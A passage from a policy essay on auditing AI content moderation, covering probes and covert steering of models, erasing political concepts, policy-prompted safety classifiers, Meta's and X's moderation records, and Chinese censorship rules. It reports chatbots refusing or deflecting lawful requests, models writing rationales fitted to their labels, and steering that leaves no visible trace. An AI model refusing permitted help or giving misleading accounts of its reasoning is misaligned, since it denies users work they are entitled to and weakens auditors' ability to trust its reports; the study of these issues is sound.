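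An auditor is therefore unlikely to find a single component that turns censorship on or off. An auditor who tests components one at a time could even clear a model wrongly, since each might have almost no effect alone. In Phi-4-mini, the policy showed up only when Frank disabled many components together, and he already knew which behaviour he was looking for.

### A vector that reads opinions can also change them

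The weights of a probe can also be used to steer the model. Since *w* is the direction in which a concept increases, adding a multiple of it to the model's internal activity strengthens the concept, and subtracting one weakens it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, demonstrated both detection and steering on eight open models with one to eight billion parameters. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines. They then used three methods, including the probe described above, to find the directions that separated left from right on economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. At the best layers, the probes correctly identified the leaning of new statements 92% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the model.

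The researchers also used directions of this kind to steer the models' answers. When asked whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth, Mistral-7B discussed the harms of inheritance if steered to the left and defended it if steered to the right. Stronger steering made the answers less coherent.

Nobody reading the question and the answer could tell that the model had been steered. A platform could in principle steer a moderation model in the same way, making it harsher towards criticism of the police without changing the rule, the threshold or the original weights. An auditor who had received only a copy of the weights would also miss this, and would need to inspect the system as it runs.

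The study also shows that a probe can measure something other than what its label suggests. In an early layer of Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality (a left-wing position) had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for authority in civil matters (a right-wing one). In a late layer, the correlation was −0.17. Similarly, a probe meant to detect incitement might partly detect anger at officials. An auditor who relied on it would mistake anger for incitement, and a platform that used it for moderation would remove the wrong posts.

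### What happens when a model cannot tell that a prompt is political

Interventions can also help show whether a model refuses a political request because the request is harmful or because it is political, which the model's decisions alone leave open. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that the platform had removed, or that governments had asked it to withhold, in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The rest were questions sensitive in China, adapted to other countries. They then used a mathematical method to erase the concept of politics from the models' internal activity while preserving other aspects of the prompt, including its harmfulness, as much as possible.

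Erasing politics reduced refusals from 63% to 15% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% in OLMo 7B. The erasure should have made little difference if harm alone had driven the refusals, so the result suggests that Llama in particular was reacting to the political content. It also suggests that such sensitivity is not limited to Chinese models.

Another explanation is that erasing a concept damages the model. Yadav and colleagues exclude irrelevant or nonsensical answers from the refusal rate, so it would not reflect such damage. The results for the study's two safety classifiers, its closest equivalent to moderation models, give reason for concern. LlamaGuard 3 labelled 44% of the prompts unsafe before the erasure and stopped working altogether afterwards. PromptGuard, which looks for malicious input, hardly changed, from 95.9% to 95.7%. It is hard to say whether LlamaGuard 3 failed because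 it relied on political content or because the erasure damaged it.

The researchers also ran a simpler test that needed no access to the models' internals. They replaced each prompt with a neutral question about whether the model could answer questions on that topic. A version of DeepSeek R1 refused 12% of these, and Llama 3.3 70B refused 1%. An outsider could run a similar test on a platform by submitting both the protest post and a dry announcement of the same gathering. That would show whether the subject or the wording was responsible for the platform's decision, with much less effort than an erasure and no risk of breaking the model.

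### When the rule is in the prompt

All of this assumes that the rule is in the weights, which isn't true of some moderation models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models with downloadable weights that label content according to any written policy the user supplies. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, its software gives the model the policy as the system message, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the text it has to judge. The model then reasons about the text and ends with VIOLATION or SAFE.

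Suppose the policy tells the model to flag posts that call for violence. The model should label the protest post SAFE. If someone adds the sentence "Treat any call to gather at a police building as a call for violence", the same model should label it VIOLATION. The minister now needs only that added sentence, and doesn't have to retrain the model, use a probe or know how the model works. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents this flexibility as the main advantage, since the developer always chooses the policy and can easily revise it. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule about discussing cheats. But anyone who can edit the policy can change what the model flags, and that may be someone other than the developer.

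The weights of such a model are nearly useless to an auditor without the policy text, because the gaming forum and the censor use the same weights. She needs the exact policy that the platform used for each decision, with a record of who changed it and when. The model's written reasoning might help, because a model that applied the added sentence would probably mention it. But this evidence is limited, because Liu and colleagues found at Meta that models can write rationales to fit the label.

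Platforms also have reasons to keep using conventional classifiers. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger safety model achieved 46.3% accuracy on OpenAI's own multi-policy test, compared with 43.2% for the bigger GPT-5. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks. An inspector may therefore find both kinds of model on one platform, and would have to look for the minister's change in a different place in each.

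| How the platform made the change | Best evidence of it | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the threshold | Decision log or history of settings | Nothing |
| Added a sentence to the prompt | The policy text stored with each decision | A way to rerun posts under the old and new texts |
| Retrained the model | Scores for the same posts before and after | A way to compare the two versions without relying on the platform's answers |
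| Steered the model while it ran | Inspection of the running system | A baseline for comparison |

### What an auditor gains and what a censor gains

White-box access helps an auditor most when a model is retrained. Black-box tests can find a hidden rule only if the auditor happens to submit a post that triggers it. With the weights from before and after the change, she can run as many posts as she likes through both versions and look for the kinds whose scores changed. She can also be sure that the answers come from the model she holds. Goyal and colleagues found internal access decisive for catching a developer who returned false answers.

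Probes can then suggest why the scores moved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several AI companies and universities, recommends using them only for this kind of suggestion. A probe detects a correlation, and the model may not use the information the probe finds. Probes also find only concepts that someone thought to look for, so an auditor testing for a rule about the police would not discover one about a mining company. Newer methods may ease this problem. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has trained it to translate its own internal activity into readable text, so an investigator need not choose the concept in advance. She would still have to check that the translation was accurate.

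A censor, by contrast, already knows the rule and wants to find out whether the platform has carried out his order. He can often check by posting test messages and seeing which disappear, but the platform may notice the test accounts and treat them differently. With the model's weights, he can privately test thousands of phrasings, including the puns and code words that critics use to get round filters, and send the platform a list of those that still score too low. In the previous section's model of obedience, this raises *p*, the chance of catching a platform that disobeys.

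Internal evidence can even expose a platform's quiet resistance. Suppose the platform told the government that its model was not good at recognising coded criticism of the police. If a probe could read that criticism from the model's activity while the model's scores stayed low, the government would have reason to doubt the excuse. The model would be like Yi, which recognised political content but did not act on it. The censor could treat this pattern as evidence of disobedience, though an auditor concerned with free expression would count it in the platform's favour.

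Sharkey and colleagues mention checking companies' compliance with domestic regulation as a speculative use of interpretability. Such checks would work equally well for a regulation that protected lawful speech and for one that banned it.

Access to a platform's weights gives a censor only limited help, though. A government can build a detector for dissent without them. Frank built a fairly good one from a small open model with 48 prompts, and writing a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard might take an afternoon. The platform's own weights would also let the government check the platform. The auditor's gain is limited too, because an official who wants deniability can lower a threshold or add a line to a prompt, and neither changes the weights. For most of the changes in the table, an auditor would learn more from a reliable history of settings and policy texts.

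### How reliable the tools are

The experiments do not closely resemble a working moderation system. The models that Frank compared, like those of Hu and colleagues, had fewer than ten billion parameters. Yadav and colleagues erased politics from two small chatbots and two safety classifiers. A chatbot's refusal may also depend on different mechanisms from a score that a platform compares with a threshold. Frank lists content moderation among the areas where his account still needs testing.

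The results can also depend on how many prompts are used. Frank measured the overlap in Yi between the internal direction for political sensitivity and the direction for refusing harmful requests, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The overlap was 0.83 with 8 pairs of safety prompts, which would suggest that the model treated political topics as dangerous, but only 0.06 with 120 pairs. An auditor who stopped at 8 pairs could have accused the developer of something that the larger sample did not support.

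In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that interpretability had produced few tools that made leading AI systems safer in practice. Two of the leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues described the Google DeepMind team's turn towards practical problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. One reason, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it riskier to rely on outputs and written explanations alone. Anthropic already uses monitors based on its interpretability tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic also built them with full access to its own models and the people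 who trained them, and an outside auditor of a platform would have less access to both.

Some people have an interest in overstating what interpretability can show. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against regulation by telling a UK House of Lords committee that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. Sharkey and colleagues cite this claim and call it false. A platform could make the same claim to vouch for a model that no outsider has tested, and a government could use it to justify demanding a model's weights.

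## What has outside scrutiny of moderation uncovered?

In October 2023, Meta made a change much like the one the minister wanted. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, hateful comments surged on Instagram, and the company lowered the score at which its filters would hide a comment as hostile, normally 80%. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta first cut this threshold to 40% across the region, then to 25% for Palestinians when violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A comment that scored 30% would then have been hidden if it came from the Palestinian territories but not if it came from Israel.

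Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and a colleague used internal documents to reveal the second cut in the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). Meta said it made the cut because more of the comments from Palestinians broke its rules, and nobody has shown that a government asked for the change. Meta had announced on 13 October that it was temporarily lowering thresholds, as Human Rights Watch noted in *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), but the difference in thresholds between populations became known only through the documents. The Oversight Board later reported that Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

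Users could not have discovered this by comparing their experiences, because a hidden comment looks the same whatever the threshold was. The case for access rests on discoveries like this one, where a company's decision affected what a whole population could say and those people had no way to see it.

### Wrongful removals in Arabic and Hebrew

In May 2021, the planned eviction of Palestinian families from a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem set off protests and then fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were silencing them, and the Oversight Board called for an independent examination. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which released its report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts*, in 2022. BSR interviewed Meta employees and affected people, reviewed individual removals and analysed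 internal data on enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew.

BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also flagged suspect Arabic posts before anyone reported them at much higher rates than Hebrew posts, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Without a Hebrew classifier, more rule-breaking Hebrew posts stayed online, which harmed both Israelis and Palestinians. BSR also suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more mistakes with the Palestinian dialect, and that some posts went to reviewers who did not understand it.

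One error came from an employee of a Meta contractor rather than a classifier. While copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, the employee added #AlAqsa to a block list, which hid the hashtag from search results. People were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered during prayers.

BSR found no intentional bias, but it did find several cases in which policies that looked neutral affected Arabic speakers more. It had no figures for how much rule-breaking content each language contained, so it could not say what the removal rates should have been. Meta supplied the internal data, which BSR did not consider good enough to publish in detail. BSR also warns in a disclaimer that its findings should not be treated as an audit.

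Meta (2025) says in its final update that it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, including four things it was doing before the review. Since November 2024, a new system has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no measurement of them. It dropped plans to tell users more precisely why a post broke the rules, citing other priorities.

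Human Rights Watch had no internal access. In October 2023 it asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for evidence that any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine had been censored. Its researchers reviewed 1,285 emailed reports and excluded those they could not substantiate or confirm to be about peaceful content. Of the 1,050 remaining cases, 1,049 involved support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

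That ratio does not measure bias, because people chose whether to answer the call, and Human Rights Watch says its sample may not reflect the overall distribution of censorship. The individual cases are stronger evidence. Several users had a picture of a dead man holding his dead daughter removed under the rule against nudity, although both were fully clothed. In more than 300 cases, users supplied evidence that they had been unable to appeal. Human Rights Watch could document these mistakes but not how often they happened. BSR was able to compare rates, though it published few of the underlying cases.

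EU law now requires the largest platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official language of the member states. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages in the second half of 2025. Neither Arabic nor Hebrew is among the 24, so a gap like the one BSR found could persist without appearing in the figures.

### Government requests that leave no public trace

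When a government asks Meta to remove a post under local law, Meta generally blocks it only in that country and counts the restriction in a public report. If an official instead reports the post for breaking Meta's own rules, Meta may remove it worldwide. In that case, according to Human Rights Watch, the user does not learn of the government's role and the public report does not mention it.

Human Rights Watch compared two published figures for 2021 to show how much goes unreported through the second route. Israel's Cyber Unit, which sends such requests from the State Attorney's Office, made 5,990 that year. About 90% went to Facebook and Instagram, and platforms complied with 82% of the total. Meta reported 291 restrictions under Israeli law for the same year. If Meta complied at the average rate, it granted about 4,400 of the unit's requests, or 15 times the number it reported. The two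 counts may not match exactly, since one request can cover several posts.

Secrecy about government involvement in moderation can keep users from challenging removals in court. *What Should We Know About Government Influence on Content Moderation?* (Bernard, 2023) reports a panel at which Emma Llansó, a free-expression advocate, described a challenge to the Cyber Unit in Israel's Supreme Court. The court held in 2021 that the users had no standing because they could not show that the government had been involved in removing their posts, and only Meta and the Cyber Unit had that evidence.

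In 2025, Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts* reported from leaked internal Meta data that the company had complied with 94% of Israel's takedown requests since October 2023. A high rate does not prove that Meta was deferring to Israel, since officials who reported only rule-breaking posts would also succeed most of the time.

The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026) describes Meta records that include Israeli requests to remove posts that mourned Ayatollah Khamenei or showed Iranian missiles hitting Israel. Some requests cited only Meta's rules and did not claim that the post was illegal. They also reused, word for word, a passage about the October 7 attack from earlier requests about the war in Gaza. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, took this as a sign that Israeli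 officials did not expect careful review.

Meta replied that anyone can report a post and that it applies the same policies whoever does so. It has also refused at least one Israeli request, for a general ban on images of war damage in Israel, according to a source of The Intercept. But even if Meta treats every report the same way, enforcement can be uneven when posts are reported selectively. Neil Chilson, another member of Bernard's panel, compared this to a speed trap where everyone is speeding but the police hear only about supporters of one party.

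The reviews also exposed the influence of the United States. Meta bans praise of "dangerous organisations" and relies heavily on American terrorist lists to identify them. Hamas is on the lists and governs in Gaza, so Palestinians are more likely than Israelis to break the rule when they discuss their own politics. BSR accepted that US law on support for terrorists binds Meta. Human Rights Watch countered that, as far as is publicly known, the law does not forbid listed groups from using free social media, let alone other people from praising them.

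Disclosure has improved little. In August 2021, Meta agreed to an Oversight Board recommendation to publish the number of government requests made under Meta's own rules. In December 2025, it was still working out how to log them, which it said was difficult because requests arrive in many formats.

### X's contradictory filings

Outsiders can sometimes find discrepancies in a company's account of its moderation without a leak, by comparing what it has published in different places. EU law requires large platforms to publish periodic transparency reports and to submit their individual moderation decisions to a Commission database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They compared the platforms by number of decisions, grounds, restrictions,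 types of content, speed and use of automation, then checked the results against each platform's own reports.

X had filed 466,400 statements and marked every one as involving no automation. In its transparency report for the 54 days from late August 2023, X attributed 36.5% of its 56,000 actions on content and 74.3% of its 2 million actions on accounts to automation, or about 1.5 million actions in total. The two periods overlapped only partly, but this cannot explain the difference between 1.5 million and zero.

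Synthetic media, such as deepfakes, accounted for 99.8% of X's statements, but in its report the most common reasons for acting on content were violent speech and abuse. X also recorded a delay of zero days for every decision. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) calls this implausible for a purely manual system, because deepfakes are hard to find by hand at scale and almost every other platform acts faster when it automates more.

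Other platforms also contradicted themselves, sometimes innocently. TikTok reported removing 45% of non-advertising content automatically, but the figure in the database was 95%. Snapchat credited hundreds of notices to the EU's official "trusted flaggers" before the EU had appointed any, apparently because Snapchat runs its own programme with the same name.

Papaevangelou and Votta noticed X's contradiction in their own data. In AlgoSoc's *Content moderation and platform observability in the Digital Services Act* (2024), they took it as a sign that X was not taking its duties seriously. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over transparency, but X's filings have hardly changed since. In their follow-up on the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found that X still marked nearly all its statements as manual. X's transparency report for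 those six months listed 20.87 million actions X took on its own initiative under its terms, none of which appeared in the database. The researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the two sets of records, but say published data cannot establish the cause.

### What outsiders can no longer check

Researchers have relied on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software request a platform's data, to study what official filings do not cover. X ended free access to its API in February 2023 and began charging up to $5,000 a month for a million posts. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024.

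*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examined the policies of X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta from 2018 to 2024 and scored 19 services against eight provisions of EU law on researchers' access. Social media platforms averaged 32 out of 100, where 100 meant full compliance. The two coders initially agreed on 78% of ratings. The scores are based on documents and published accounts, so they may miss how access works in practice.

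The study identifies three areas that no outsider can independently check: amplification (which posts a platform's algorithms promote), moderation, and coordinated activity that moves between platforms. Moderation can't be checked because no interface provides removed posts, the reasons for removal or the results of appeals. Burnat and Davidson give an example of harm in each area that came to light by other means. A whistleblower revealed Instagram's research on teenage girls' body image, users told Human Rights Watch about removed posts, and investigators needed subpoenas to reconstruct how the armed "Boogaloo" movement had organised across several sites.

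Burnat and Davidson's broader claim is that platforms restrict access as they deploy more AI. Their evidence is a list of paired events, but the pairs are loosely matched. One of the "restrictions" is Twitter's 2021 launch of an academic programme that offered researchers 10 million posts a month, more than the standard service did. Money may be a simpler explanation for some of the closures, since Reddit charges researchers for data that it also supplies to OpenAI under a commercial deal, but the blind spots exist whatever the motive.

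### Which discoveries needed special access?

| Discovery | Access that produced it | Role of legal compulsion | What the model's internals could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% threshold for Palestinians | Internal documents | None | Nothing, because the threshold is a separate setting |
| More wrongful removals in Arabic | Company data and staff, with Meta's consent | None | Possible reasons for errors with the Palestinian dialect |
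| Block on #AlAqsa | Information from staff | None | Nothing, because the block list is separate |
| Israel's removal requests | Official totals and leaks | None | Nothing |
| X's contradictory filings | Public database and reports | The law required X to publish both | Nothing |

Reporters, academics, a campaigning organisation and a hired consultancy made these discoveries and published them. They did not need a regulator to enter a company and seize its records, or access to a model's weights. Much of what they found concerned governments as well as platforms. This kind of access helped the public see what officials were doing, whereas the minister with the decision log wanted to monitor the public.

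Compulsory powers would help answer the questions these investigations left open. A regulator could demand X's internal records to find out which account of its moderation is true, or test whether the new routing system has reduced Meta's errors in Arabic. It could also check whether a sample of the posts that Israel reported broke Meta's rules. Meta has not volunteered that information, and leaks provide it only by chance.

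The case for examining the models' internals is weaker. An auditor could test BSR's suspicion about the Palestinian dialect with only black-box access, by submitting labelled posts in several dialects and counting the errors. The internals would help to explain those errors. But none of these investigators had a model's weights, so we can't tell from their work what the weights would have revealed. They could all have missed a rule that a platform had trained into its model, like the one about gatherings outside police buildings.

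### Do published findings show governments where to press?

Officials can read these findings too. Llansó told Bernard's panel that governments are learning to exploit platforms' rules, which are often stricter than the law. A company that receives a court order commonly checks its own rules first, because it knows them better than the laws of every country where it operates. An official with no legal power to ban a post may therefore still get it removed by citing the right rule. Other governments can learn of this route from a published compliance rate of 94%. They can also get an idea of which rule to cite from Human Rights Watch's account of the policy on dangerous organisations, under which Meta removes a post if the user's intention is unclear.

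But a government that makes such requests already knows how often they succeed. Israel's State Attorney's Office published the compliance rate for its requests, and The Intercept describes it as boasting about the figure. Another government could learn whether such requests work by sending a few. Secrecy mostly keeps this information from the people whose posts are removed.

Chilson, who had once answered freedom-of-information requests, argued that disclosure would also deter officials. He said they are very careful about what they ask of a platform if they know someone will log it. He thought that asking currently has almost no downside for them. The Israeli figures suggest a limit to this argument, because publishing a total does not deter an office that is proud of it.

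A user also cannot learn from a total whether the state reported her post. If the platform notified her of the report, she would have the evidence that the users in the Israeli case lacked. Llansó doubted that Russia, Turkey or China would ever disclose their own requests. Platforms could still notify users there unless the government forbade it, but a notice is much less useful to someone who has no independent court to take it to.

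## What happens when the inspecting state also censors?

China's national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), checks how platforms moderate and also tells them what to suppress. It leaves most of the censoring to companies. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the companies must monitor and remove content themselves, and that the CAC can fine them or shut them down if they fail.

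The prohibitions are broad. The 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Each company has to decide whether a call to bring candles to police headquarters does either, write its decision into its own rules, and wait to see whether officials object.

### How orders reached Weibo's censors

China Books Review's *Censors Life* (2026) describes the working day of a man who trained as a censor at Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. His boss gave out the day's directives at a morning briefing. By the time he logged on, the system had marked posts containing sensitive words. It showed phrases such as "Tiananmen massacre" in red and blocked them automatically. Milder words, such as "government", appeared in orange, and he decided whether to delete the posts containing them. This resembles the two thresholds that platforms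 elsewhere use, except that it sorts posts by their words rather than by a score.

*The business of censorship* (2016), by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), describes where such directives came from. A former employee gave CPJ several hundred pages of instructions to Weibo's censors from 2011 to 2014, which Sina, Weibo's parent company, declined to verify. According to the employee, various agencies sent orders over messaging apps to a government relations specialist at Sina, who passed them to the censorship managers. Some orders named particular posts or accounts, while others conveyed only the "spirit" of a government meeting. The CAC had the most authority, but even the Ministry of Agriculture could have posts removed.

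Weibo's managers decided how strictly to carry out these orders. In January 2013, journalists at the newspaper Southern Weekly protested that someone had rewritten their new year editorial to praise the Communist Party. The managers told censors to delete posts that called for the provincial propaganda chief to resign, but to leave ordinary negative posts alone. The next day they told censors not to be stricter than Tencent, Weibo's main competitor. Three days after that, they told censors to stop most posts on the subject from being shared, and to hide calls for protest from everyone except their authors, without telling the authors. The instruction ended with "Do not overkill." Weibo would probably have hidden the post about the police chief.

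### Disobedience that officials may not have seen

Censorship drives users away, so Sina had a commercial reason to hold back. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, annotated leaked documents from Sina Weibo and found that the company disobeyed 16% of the government's directives. He attributes this mainly to Sina's fear of censoring more strictly than Tencent, and found that orders from so many agencies made the problem worse. He also measured how well the censors had performed by retrieving censored posts from databases of hundreds of millions of Weibo posts.

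Earlier research had offered two explanations for the criticism that survives on Chinese platforms. The government might tolerate it because rulers can learn about corrupt officials and failing policies from complaints, or it might be unable to remove it all. Miller's evidence adds a third explanation, that the company has its own interests. In terms of the earlier model of obedience, user activity increased what Sina gained by disobeying, and officials who could not read its internal instructions were less likely to catch it.

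That last step is an inference, because the documents record what Sina did, not what officials knew. Some officials may have noticed the leniency and let it pass. The study also covers only one company and doesn't show how often Weibo disobeys today.

Sina followed the other 84% of directives years before China required companies to file their algorithms, so that requirement can't explain its compliance. Sina knew that Fanfou, China's earliest microblogging platform, had gone offline for 16 months in 2009 and 2010 after its users posted about riots in Urumqi. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor has reason to take orders seriously even without on-site inspections.

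### Keyword lists that regulators had already received

Chinese regulators could inspect game companies' keyword lists because they required the companies to submit the words they blocked in players' chats and user names. For Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017), Jeffrey Knockel, Lotus Ruan and Masashi Crete-Nishihata compared more than 180,000 keywords from over 200 games. They could extract many of the lists because the games stored them inside the app.

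If officials had dictated the lists, similar lists should have appeared in games from the same city or province, games of the same genre, or games that regulators approved at about the same time. But only a shared publisher or developer consistently predicted similarity. Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories* had already found uneven blocking across three live-streaming apps.

Regulators therefore required the lists but did not make them uniform. Knockel concluded that the state had made the companies decide what to censor. Officials may never have compared the lists, or they may not have minded the differences as long as nothing embarrassing appeared in the games.

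The lists are weaker evidence of disobedience than Miller's documents, because there is no directive to compare each one with. A short list might mean that a company was resisting, or that its players seldom talked about politics. The lists also don't show what human censors deleted.

Ruan compares the companies' position to sitting under an anaconda in a chandelier, an image she takes from the China scholar Perry Link. The snake seldom has to strike, because the people below adjust their behaviour to avoid provoking it. If companies can't tell what would provoke the state, their safest course is to block more than anyone has asked them to.

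### From filing an algorithm to passing a test

In March 2022, China began requiring companies to file their recommendation algorithms if the algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Sheehan and Du (2022) report in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that the registry's instruction manual requires companies to give the name and source of every training dataset, state whether the inputs include personal information, and submit a security self-assessment. Some of the registered systems identify and dispose of illegal content, so they are effectively moderation models.

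The public sees about a page per algorithm. According to Weibo's filing for its list of trending searches, the system adds up how often people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate. Anyone could have guessed this without the filing. Officials see more, but apparently not the code, and they may not understand everything they receive. Employees of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry was useful to the state, because officials could learn from it what to ask for next.

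Generative AI brought a much more demanding procedure. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through it. Before releasing a chatbot, a company submits its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a self-assessment, and creates accounts so that officials can try the model. If the officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. No company formally fails, but the process can go on for a long time.

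Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say many firms now only register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan's reading for public chatbots, although the lawyers sometimes contradicted one another and the procedure kept changing.

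Companies could not always tell what officials wanted. Euronews (2024) reports that the tests included questions about politics and President Xi Jinping. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times interview with an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, who said a CAC team carried out its audit in the company's conference room. The company failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked other companies for advice, and passed the second time after "a bit of guessing and adjusting".

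By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing procedure, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's periodic notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications built on models that had already completed the procedure.

A national standard has since made the tests clearer. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks that a service must control. The first group covers breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image and undermining social stability. Companies build three banks of test questions and update them at least once a month.

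| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for the manual test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A model should refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled forbidden questions and at most 15 of 300 sampled permitted ones. These rates appear in an appendix marked "for reference", so they are a recommended way to show compliance, not strictly a legal minimum.

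A company can't pass with a model that refuses every political question, because the third bank must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The standard therefore counts both kinds of error in the earlier model of penalties. But it protects the answers the state wants people to receive, which don't necessarily include criticism of a police chief.

Officials can do all this without the model's weights. They read documents and ask the model questions, which is black-box access. The standard leaves companies to search their own models for hidden backdoors. It also calls for measures such as suspending service for users who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy" information, so companies have to monitor users as well as the model.

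The CAC has also intervened in moderation models. Pan and Xu quote its report on a 2025 campaign against AI abuse, during which the companies 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved their models' accuracy at blocking pornography and politically sensitive content. More accurate models would let fewer critics' posts through.

### The same request about a different country

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what chatbots developed under these rules will help people do. Their study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, is separate from the one on moderation scores at Meta. They compared four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) with four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and also tested two small models with downloadable weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

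Each request came from an imaginary ordinary citizen who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. The researchers wrote requests on 18 policy topics, including the minimum wage and rules for public assemblies, and varied three features: the setting (China, a foreign democracy or an invented place), the citizen's activity (organising other people, or researching and writing alone) and the citizen's position on the government's policy (support or opposition). This produced 216 political requests, and the researchers added 12 non-political ones for comparison. When they changed the setting, they replaced only the city names and the word for the government.

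| Models | Refused: China | Refused: foreign democracy | Refused: invented place | Refused: organising others | Refused: working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

These figures are for requests in English. Kimi offered a practical plan when asked to help with a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers changed the city to Chinese ones, it declined and recommended official channels.

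The Chinese models refused more often when a citizen wanted to mobilise others than when the citizen worked alone, even if the request supported the government. Refusal rates rose from 23.6% to 53.7% for requests that supported the government and from 41.7% to 65.7% for requests that opposed it. Organising a non-political event, such as a charity book drive, raised refusals by only 8 percentage points. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often left harsh criticism alone and concentrated on posts that could bring people together. If we move the protest post to China, it combines the two features that raised refusals most, a Chinese setting and an invitation to gather.

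But the models were less selective than the theory predicts. They refused about 42% of requests that opposed the government and involved nobody else. When the researchers asked the models to classify these requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled them as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time, while the fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of the items. Probe studies had found a similar gap between what a model recognises and what it does. Liu and colleagues point out that blocking harmless criticism may even hurt the government, because it loses information about what people are unhappy with.

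The researchers then repeated the experiment in Chinese on the four Chinese models. Organising others raised refusals by 29.2 percentage points, close to the 27.1 in English, but the effect of naming China shrank from 62 points to about 20. Someone who looked only at refusals might conclude that the models were less protective of the Chinese state in Chinese.

Many of the answers that were not refusals still gave little help, because the models sent users to official channels or qualified their advice too heavily. These deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. When the researchers counted them as failures to help, the gap between China and other countries widened, although it stayed smaller than in English. An audit that counts only refusals would therefore record deflections as compliance. The Chinese results are preliminary because two AI reviewers coded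 the answers and the researchers have yet to resolve the reviewers' disagreements. For the English results, the AI reviewers' final coding agreed closely with that of human coders on a sample of 480 answers.

The official tests may encourage deflection. The Chinese standard allows a model to refuse at most 5% of permitted questions, so a company could meet that limit with a model that replies politely but gives no information. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and a strict examiner might count an empty reply as a refusal.

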